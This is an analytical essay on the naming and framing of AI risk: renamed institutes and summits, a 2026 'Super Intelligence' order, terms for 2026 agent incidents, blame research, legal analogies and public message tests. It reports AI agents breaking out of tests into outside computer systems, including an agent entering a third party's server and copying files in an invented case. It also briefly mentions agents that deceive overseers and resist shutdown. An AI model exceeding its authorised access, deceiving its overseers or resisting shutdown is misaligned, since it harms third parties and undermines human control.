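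Some of the new tasks soon led to published work. In September 2025 the center released an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable and less secure than American ones. In 2024, under its old name, the institute had worked with its British counterpart to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The shift changed what the public hears about, but the statement that set the new tasks would have had the same effect under the old name.

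Supporters of testing were generally relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of an advocacy group that favours oversight of AI. The group had a reason to praise continuity, since doing so makes continuity easier to defend. NIST later removed "Safety Institute" from the name of the consortium of outside organisations that helps it and gave the consortium a new focus on innovation and adoption, but it told prospective members that much of the previous work would continue.

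The order of events shows that the American name mostly followed the policy. The president had withdrawn the order behind the institute, and NIST had rewritten the partners' agreement, before Lutnick renamed the institute. The new name may still have helped the center survive. Fortune noted that Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing, and if he wanted to keep them, he needed a name the president could accept. "Recurrent flooding" probably gave Virginia's Republicans a similarly acceptable name.

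### Titles of the international summits

The word "safety" disappeared from the titles of the international AI summits sooner than from the names of the institutes. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France with the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Each host chose its own title, so the names reflect the priorities of four governments more than a change of mind by one body.

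The Seoul meeting had a misleading title. It didn't include the word "safety", but sixteen companies promised there to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. As the meeting opened, the US Department of Commerce announced plans for a global network of safety institutes. These were arguably firmer commitments on safety than any governments had obtained at Bletchley Park.

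By the Paris summit, the programme had changed along with the title. The American vice-president, JD Vance, called for less regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. British officials complained that it did not deal adequately with national security. Three days after the summit closed, Kyle announced the AI Security Institute. The preference for security therefore came before the institute's new name, which supports reading the name as an announcement of that preference.

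Indian officials organised their summit around "people, planet and progress" and made safe and trusted AI one of seven working themes. Safety stayed on the agenda but shared it with many more topics. A diplomat who wanted binding limits would have had less time to argue for them in Delhi than at Bletchley Park, and could have expected this from the summit's title.

### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump went further than any earlier government by renaming the technology itself. Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), this applies only to letters, websites, reports and policy documents that have no basis in statute. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the order justifies the change on the grounds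 that today's leading systems have outgrown the traditional idea of artificial intelligence. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the new term.

The exception for statutes is important because Congress defined "artificial intelligence" in a 2020 law, and agencies, courts and committees will keep using that definition whatever term the websites use. In the paperwork case, Congress wrote "burden" into an act and gave one office the power to measure it. But the word used in this order doesn't change anyone's authority, at least until the new definition exists and some rule or budget depends on it.

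Other official uses of the term also come with few obligations. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump as writing that companies had joined a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in which they "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People". That is the language of a pledge, and a pledge to a president doesn't create a duty that a court could enforce in the way a statute does. The US government also uses the term for its new dialogue with China, while China has kept a plainer name for the same talks. The difference will become a problem only if the two governments try to write down what the talks cover.

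Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the order, and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Its other leaders run consumer protection, defence research and the federal workforce. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the people the force will consult, including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities and on what the government should do.

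The name did little to shape the Force, since Trump had said a month earlier, before it had a title, that he would set up an AI task force. Its membership is a better guide to the policy. A report written under an intelligence chief will probably contain a lot about foreign rivals, and Clayton has already told an interviewer that "the risk of not being first is high".

The order could still affect the argument over AI risk. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something that doesn't exist yet, an intellect far better than people at almost everything. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning it. If every federal website uses the word for the chatbots people already have on their phones, a ban on superintelligence will sound absurd to anyone who hasn't followed the debate. There is no evidence that the White House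 intended this. But people who want to warn about future systems may need a new word, because their clearest one now also refers to current systems.

### Words for the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) reached computer systems outside the tests that companies were running on them. Companies, officials and reporters described these events in different terms, including "rogue", "escape", "hack", "breach" and "misconfigured". Most of these words are defensible, but they imply different culprits.

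An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a developer pays a contractor to test how good its new agent is at finding weaknesses in computer systems. During the test the agent enters a server belonging to a shipping firm that has nothing to do with either company, and copies some files. Everyone accepts these facts, and only the word varies:

| Word | Type of cause | Who has to answer | Likely remedy |
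|---|---|---|---|
| "Rogue" | Intentional, with the model as the actor | The model | Retrain it or shut it down |
| "Escape" | Intentional for the model, inadvertent for its keeper | The developer | Stronger containment |
| "Hack" | Intentional, on the pattern of a human crime | Whoever was running the agent | Prosecution |
| "Breach" | Inadvertent, through weak defences | Often the shipping firm | Notices to customers, better security |
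| "Misconfigured" | Inadvertent, through somebody's mistake | The contractor | Correct the settings and check them next time |
| "Incident" | Accidental, until somebody adds a cause | Nobody | A report |

"Hack" sounds the most serious of these but may not lead to a conviction. The main American computer crime law punishes a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. The agent isn't a person, and the contractor's staff didn't intend it to enter that server. A prosecutor who treats the incident as a hack could therefore spend months looking for criminal intent that nobody had.

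The term "breach" can place the duty to report on the victim. Under European data protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, regardless of who took it. If the copied files included customers' addresses, the shipping firm would have a legal deadline for reporting the incident, but the developer might not.

"Misconfigured" is the most convenient word for a developer, though it may also be accurate. It frames the event as a mistake in one test that can be fixed quickly. It doesn't explain why the agent continued once it was outside the test environment, and another contractor with perfect settings would still be testing the same agent.

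None of the six words fits Stone's mechanical story, in which a machine does what somebody designed or trained it to do, though that may be the most useful story here. The developer trained the agent to find ways into computers, but did not want it to get into this target. The agent's skill therefore has a mechanical cause and its choice of target an inadvertent one, and both result from decisions about training. The remedies would include changing what developers reward during training, and perhaps requiring somebody outside the company to approve such tests beforehand. "Rogue" obscures those training decisions by casting the agent as a rebel, and "misconfigured" obscures them by tracing the cause only as far as the contractor.

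Officials have begun to choose among these words. According to STL.News, one of the Super Intelligence Force's tasks is to look at how organisations report AI-related "breaches, hacks and other incidents" and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. "Breaches" and "hacks" are computer security terms, and that field already has agencies, forms and deadlines. If the Force keeps to those terms, the obvious result is a new category on an existing cybersecurity form. That would help officials learn about events they need to respond to, but it would seem inadequate to anyone who thinks the main problem is how developers train their agents. The Force may still examine what developers do, because its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices how companies treat consumers.

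Journalists at Axios divide the wider danger along the same lines, into "humans with superpowers", who use AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, and "machines with agency", which deceive their overseers and resist being shut down. Both labels leave the developer in the background. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, put developers in the foreground when he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Gambling implies that the companies know they may cause harm but don't intend to, which places them close to the cigarette makers who went on selling.

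### Does calling AI an agent protect its makers?

Many people who dislike words such as "rogue" fear that they let a company blame its machine. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) show at least that people in the industry care about who is responsible. They interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. Assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society was one of four difficulties that led people to adopt one frame or another. One of the main disputes was whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a "digital mind". They also cite an earlier warning by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can mistake the machine's autonomy for that of the people who build and use it.

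Experiments have tested whether a change of frame changes whom people blame, which interviews can't show. The results are more mixed than the critics might expect.

The evidence that comes closest to supporting them is from Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, who in 2022 published eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants read that either an algorithm or a human recruiter had discriminated. They were less outraged when it was the algorithm, less inclined to hold the company responsible and less likely to find it legally liable. They apparently saw less wrongdoing for anyone to answer for because they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. The company was therefore protected by the algorithm's perceived lack of agency.

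In 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested how wording affects credit, using a portrait made with the help of an AI system that Christie's had sold for about $432,000. They described the system to some people as a tool the artist used and to others as an agent that created the work. People who were told it was an agent gave less credit to the artist and more to the technologists who had built the system. If blame works like credit, calling an AI an agent would shift blame from the person using it to its maker.

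In 2024 Minjoo Joo reported three studies of harm in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more. She also looked for a matching fall in blame for the company involved, but presented that result more tentatively. People can blame both, so more blame for the system need not mean less for the company.

These results fit together better if the AI's operator and its developer are considered separately. Describing AI as an agent seems to reduce mainly the responsibility assigned to whoever was operating it, which in the invented test is the contractor. Readers might blame the developer less if the AI is called "misconfigured" and more if it is called "rogue", since they may well ask who made a rogue agent. But none of the three experiments used a security incident, and credit for a painting is weak evidence about blame for a break-in.

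People often blame the nearest human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver, who had been watching her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management and the state's oversight. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The courts reached that result without anyone calling the car an agent, which suggests that the rules for assigning fault mattered more than the description of the machine.

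### Analogies and the rules that come with them

Courts and regulators seldom have a rule for a new technology, so they ask what it resembles. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed AI metaphors in law and policy and collected 55 analogies, among them AI as a tool, a brain, an alien mind and a weapon. He argues that they can influence every stage of regulation, from whether an issue gets attention to how a judge reads an old statute. Names affect remedies more strongly this way than by persuading the public. Once a judge accepts that a new thing is a kind of product or driver, the rules for products or drivers apply, including who can be sued and what the plaintiff has to prove.

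Two court cases from the early internet bear on the events of 2026. In 2000, a federal court in California ordered a company called Bidder's Edge to stop using software that visited the auction site eBay up to 100,000 times a day to collect prices. The court treated the servers as eBay's property and the visits as a trespass. Three years later, the state's supreme court refused to extend the idea to a former Intel employee who had sent unwanted emails to the company's staff, because the messages hadn't damaged Intel's computers. The trespass analogy determined which question the judges asked, but the answer still depended on the facts.

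Several analogies for AI already come with rules of their own:

| If AI is like | Existing rules | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Liability for defects | The maker |
| An employee | Employers answer for their staff | The company using it |
| A dangerous animal | Strict liability, whatever care was taken | The keeper |
| A speaker | Protection of free speech | Often nobody |

The word "escape" likens an AI agent to a captive animal. English and American law have long held the keeper of a tiger liable for harm it does after getting out, even if the cage was sound. A developer who says that its agent escaped may be choosing the worst analogy for itself.

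Parties to a lawsuit argue for the analogy that suits them. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about a discount, the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. In Florida, a mother sued the makers of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her teenage son's death. The company argued that the constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to decide at that stage that the output was speech, and let the mother's claims about a defective product continue.

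The word "agent" has a different meaning in law, where an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who is generally responsible for what the agent does. A federal judge in California used that sense in 2024 when she allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, whose software screens candidates, was an agent of the employers that used it. Under that argument, Workday could be held liable as well as its customers. American legal scholars have traditionally held that a computer program can't be an agent, only an instrument of the person using it. The fear that agency language lets everyone escape blame may be reasonable for news coverage, but it is much weaker in court, because both approaches hold a person or a company responsible.

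Analogies can suggest new laws too. Axios points out that hardly anybody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A regulator must approve all three before a company may sell or operate them, so a reader who accepts the comparison is close to accepting that AI should need a licence. An opponent would say that engineers know how planes fail and have decades of crash records, whereas nobody can yet write an equivalent test for an AI system. That is a fair objection to copying aviation rules closely, but it isn't much of an argument for allowing the system to be released.

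The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective AI system will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence, and the maker will no longer be able to argue that software isn't a product.

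## Message tests of AI risk with the public

Campaigners who want governments to act on advanced AI have begun testing which harms to talk about. In two recent comparisons, one American and one British, human extinction came last, behind harms such as lost jobs and environmental damage. The researchers advise campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise. Doing so would probably attract people to public meetings, but it is much less clear whether those people would support laws against loss of control over AI, because hardly anyone has tested that.

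### Two rankings of harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report on a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They work for two non-profits, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and for Blue State, a campaign agency. They name no outside funder. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would do least.

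Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling. Each message appeared about three times per person and about 3,500 times in all. A message's score rises when people pick it as the best of four and falls when they pick it as the worst. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst about equally often. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons scored moderately well, and existential risk scored lowest.

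Because people have to choose, they can't call everything important. But the scores are purely relative. Three messages that would persuade 30, 29 and 28 people in a hundred to sign a petition would come out in the same order as three that would persuade 30, 10 and none, though a campaigner would treat the two cases very differently. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, since they weren't given a petition to sign.

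Each theme was represented by only three messages. Mental health did badly largely because of one, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it the theme's average rises to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues think that the theme matters more than the writing, but a different set of extinction messages might also have done better. They slightly overstate the result in their abstract, where they call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the paper itself, they report that the theme came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

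Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, ran the British comparison in March 2026. Its pre-registered trial tested 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 adults, ranging from surveillance and biased algorithms to extinction. The Lab reported in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) that arguments about environmental damage did most to make people willing to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests a relative scale, so 14 doesn't mean that the extinction argument made 14% of its readers willing to act.

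The Lab did measure some behaviour. Across all the arguments, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. If the Lab divided participants evenly, about 300 read each argument. With a quarter of them signing, the rates for two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The difference between the top and bottom arguments is therefore more reliable than the order of those in between.

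Both the Lab and one of its donors have an interest in this result. The Lab published it in an article urging foundations to pay for campaigns against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. The same article reports that Climate Emergency Fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab's appeal on Manifund for money for the research, lists that fund among the Lab's recent donors. This doesn't mean that the fund paid for or influenced the trial, and pre-registration makes it harder to adjust an analysis afterwards.

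Extinction ranked similarly in both tests, but jobs came first in America and well down the list in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, so we can't tell whether one would have beaten jobs there. Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups in which people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. Many thought the remedy was their own responsibility and that they should retrain, which leaves a campaign with worried people who don't ask the government for anything.

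Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the Lab's trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is a correlation, and people who are ready to protest may be angrier to begin with. It fits what Stone wrote about blame, because people are usually angry at somebody. People angry about a proposed data centre can blame the company that wants to build it and the councillors who might approve it, but most messages about extinction describe a danger without naming anyone who is causing it.

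### What last place leaves open

An argument can rank last in message tests and still affect people's views. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three pre-registered experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained much more concerned about immediate harms, the same ranking as in the message tests.

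A much smaller pilot by Noah Wilson supports the same conclusion. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, covering expert opinion, AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. The story did best, but the differences between the texts could have been due to chance. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, and there was no comparison group. He also asked people to judge how much the text had just changed their minds, which many will overstate out of politeness.

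Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The researchers admit that they borrowed these ideas from other subjects and have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI. They also address a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion despite being about mass death. They answer that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This seems right, but it weakens their first explanation. If the film moved people because they knew what a destroyed city looked like, messages about AI extinction may fail more because people lack a familiar example than because the messages mention death.

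### A script with a real incident

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 gave some support to that idea. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script to show which lines they like. Engagious does not name a client or report the number of participants or their scores.

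The script moved through four stages:

1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with one example.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI becomes a threat by itself.
4. Six government measures. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch", the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

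In the first round, the script asked people to worry about future catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. People who would earlier have dismissed the future problems as fearmongering then found them plausible.

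This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to talk about loss of control, but it is weak evidence because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and participants mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious also does not report trying the stages in a different order, so its advice to begin with current harms is still a hypothesis, and the incident might have worked just as well as an opening.

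Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised longer lives, more food and a tireless tutor for every child. Participants didn't believe much of it, but Engagious calls the arguments weak, and an industry campaign would presumably find stronger ones. Some conservative men already had one, that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of these men concluded that they wanted a binding international agreement, a remedy few people would expect from that group.

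### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before and after the talk, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

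The median answer rose by 20 points in one evening, mostly because of how the survey grouped the answers. People chose one of seven bands, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its band. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band before the talk and the 60% to 80% band afterwards, so the median could move by 20 points or not at all. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

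The study also had no comparison group. Soares wrote the report with Greg Kestin, who had questioned him on stage, and they acknowledge most of the survey's weaknesses. About 180 people attended, and the figures leave out half of them. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the true change was smaller. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

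The result isn't comparable with the message tests because the audience and format differed, as well as the sample size. People who spend an evening hearing about a book with that title are already interested. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. Their median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a similar survey that year. They then heard a 13-minute talk and a 35-minute conversation, and had another 13 minutes for questions. Participants in message tests read a sentence or a short text, usually unsolicited and for a small payment, and can't raise an objection and hear the answer.

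Both kinds of study can therefore be right. A long argument may persuade people who would have skipped past a slogan. Among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the risk before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Talks may work best on newcomers, if campaigners can persuade them to attend, though only one person in the sample had heard nothing about the subject.

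### What people want a law to do

The studies so far offer little evidence about remedies, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about them directly. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 people for the study in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal randomly combined three features: whether it aimed at innovation or safety, whether government or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one added to a proposal's chances of being preferred.

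People's strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. They also preferred government regulation to self-regulation by firms, and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were about a quarter as large and varied between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Political ideology made no difference to any of these preferences.

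A 12-point gap is respectable for an experiment of this kind, but "safety" is easy to favor when the proposals mention no drawbacks. A real safety law would come with estimates of lost growth or of Chinese companies catching up. The preference was also weaker among highly educated, high-income respondents with managerial or professional jobs, who most resemble the people who write laws.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, each after a short, balanced account of the benefits and risks. The preference for safety was much the same in all three. But people wanted government in charge of AI in policing and warfare, while they had no clear preference between government and firms for the workplace. Support for international rules was modest for the workplace and stronger for warfare. People who think of AI mainly as a matter of jobs may therefore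 be less inclined to want the kind of authority that could deal with a dangerous system.

### Four things a test can measure

Suppose a nurse reads an article about extinction from AI. She rates her concern at eight out of ten and says she would support a law requiring independent tests. When asked what the government should deal with first, she says hospital waiting times. She does nothing further because she can't think of anything to do. A month later, she hears that a company wants to build a data centre behind her house. Her concern about that is five out of ten, but she goes to the planning meeting.

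She hasn't contradicted herself. A study of concern would find that extinction matters more to her, a study of willingness to act would find the opposite, and a study of priorities would put both of them below hospitals. The AI studies differ in much the same way:

| Study | People | What they gave | Result for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | The message most and least likely to make them act | Last of six themes |
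| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act, and a petition | Last of 11 arguments |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people | Concern about different harms | Headlines raised it |
| Engagious | American focus groups | Reactions to a script | Plausible after a real example |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | An estimate of the probability | Average up 6 points |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 people in seven countries | A choice between regulations | Not tested |

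Polls can show a wide gap between what concerns people and what they say would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of people say that losing control of AI concerns them. In Seismic's own survey of some 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but loss of control is clearly a common worry. It scores poorly only when people are asked what would make them act. Seismic's survey also found that people rank AI as a whole below war, climate change and unemployment, which is a problem for campaigners whichever harm they emphasize.

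Older research on framing found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. But a law can pass without its supporters marching for it, and a legislator may care more about whether voters would object to it. Quiet support from 70% of the public could influence a legislator more than a packed town hall meeting, or much less, depending on who else is lobbying.

### From jobs to loss of control

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms, such as those to jobs and children, will produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, which they call "spillover". Their best example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Parents who want to prevent another death might demand safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and liability for companies. A government could later apply all of these measures to more dangerous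 systems. The researchers compare this to how air quality, wildlife and energy became parts of one subject called "the environment".

They admit that it could easily go wrong, for instance if legislators pass an age limit for chatbots and move on. How likely that is seems to depend on the harm. The most obvious remedies for each one differ a great deal in how much they would help with loss of control:

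| Harm in the message | Remedies it most readily suggests | Likely use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining, income support, taxes on automation | Very little |
| Harm to children | Age limits, safety tests, liability | Tests and liability could help, age limits wouldn't |
| Data centres | Planning rules, water limits, local bans | May slow companies down, unless they build elsewhere |
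| An AI agent breaking into computers | Incident reports, outside testing, shutdown plans | Direct |

By this measure, job loss is close to the worst choice, even though it was the message that did best in the American test, because displaced workers can be compensated without anyone making AI safer. Compensation could even work against safety if it took the form of a share of AI profits, since voters promised that share would have a reason to want the profits sooner.

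Campaigns against data centres have so far won remedies that matched their complaint. In 2021 Meta proposed a very large data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, and residents objected to its use of land and electricity and to the secrecy around it. Meta gave up the plan in July 2022. The Netherlands then limited data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites, Waging Nonviolence reports. This was a considerable victory, but the limit did not address what the computers would run. In Uruguay, campaigners against a Google project used the slogan "It's not drought, it's pillage", which changed an accidental story into an intentional one, in Stone's terms. Google made the project smaller and dropped water cooling, and the project then went ahead.

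Some evidence is also hopeful. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. A story about one child apparently made people curious about regulation in general. Trippenbach and colleagues rightly add that search figures are volatile, and looking up a term doesn't show support for regulation.

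The Engagious result is more useful. Participants in the first round supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included a kill switch and government testing, which are clearly remedies for loss of control. People may therefore accept such a law without hearing about extinction. But they might not need to hear about jobs either, since requiring companies to test their products sounds sensible to most people on its own. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than the general idea of "more regulation", so the name of the remedy may matter as much as the name of the harm.

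Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, and looked at which policies they wanted and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, although people knew little about the subject. They also note that AI hasn't yet become a strongly polarising issue. Demand for action on jobs could therefore grow into a broader demand, but a party could also satisfy it with minor measures.

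A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give one group a message about jobs, another a message about loss of control and a third no message, then ask everyone whether they support two laws, one creating a retraining fund and the other requiring tests for dangerous behaviour. Suppose half of the people with no message support each law. If the jobs message raises support for the fund to 58% and for testing to 57%, its effect has carried over almost completely from the fund to testing. If support for testing stays at 50%, the effect is limited to the fund. Support for testing could also fall to 45%, because people now see AI as a matter for the employment ministry. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 4,700 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. Several of the studies above were larger.

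### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Some critics think that campaigners should avoid talking about extinction for a different reason. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment). Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, goes further. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, he argues that companies promote the idea of extinction to protect themselves.

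Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he says, instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can keep the technology under control. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

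The order of events hints at a strategy, and the executives who called for a pause deserve the criticism. But Kayser-Bril gives no direct evidence of a strategy, and some of his details count against one. He notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risks of its reactors. By comparison, it would be rather odd for a company to defend itself by announcing that its product might kill everyone. He also says the warning that von der Leyen repeated came from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They did sign it, but so did hundreds of others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, who had no product to protect.

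Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risk, about immediate harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI. Reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about bias and similar harms. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The study had 10,800 participants, so a large distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up.

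This refutes the simplest version of the criticism, at least for a few headlines read in one sitting. It doesn't address the version Kayser-Bril cares about most, which concerns politicians. A survey respondent can be very worried about ten harms at once, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has less time for discrimination if it spends more on extinction. Newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited budgets, so one subject can displace another there even if readers' concerns haven't changed.

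The experiments also can't show who gains authority when a government accepts that AI might be catastrophic. Stone would expect it to go to whoever gets the job of fixing the problem. Kayser-Bril fears that it will go to the companies, because they understand the systems best. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on average would rather put government in charge than firms, and that people who see AI as risky are more supportive of regulation. But these preferences may not decide who gains authority, because the public doesn't choose the experts whom ministers consult.

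Official decisions partly support the critics on agendas. In 2025 the British government removed bias from its AI institute's remit but kept loss of control. However, ministers justified that change on national security grounds, and the European Commission retreated on the AI Act because European companies complained about its cost. Talk of extinction may have had little to do with either decision.

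## Studies of how policymakers respond

Unlike the people who take message tests, legislators hear from lobbyists every day, have party leaders to please, and can change the law. They are also hard to study, because there aren't many of them and they seldom answer surveys. The best experiment on how they respond to AI messages measured only whether someone in their office clicked on a link or came to a webinar.

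### Six emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Each office received one of six versions at random. The emails presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Every version included an invitation to a December webinar for legislators.

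One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff report that the ethical and economic versions did equally well, both overall and within each party.

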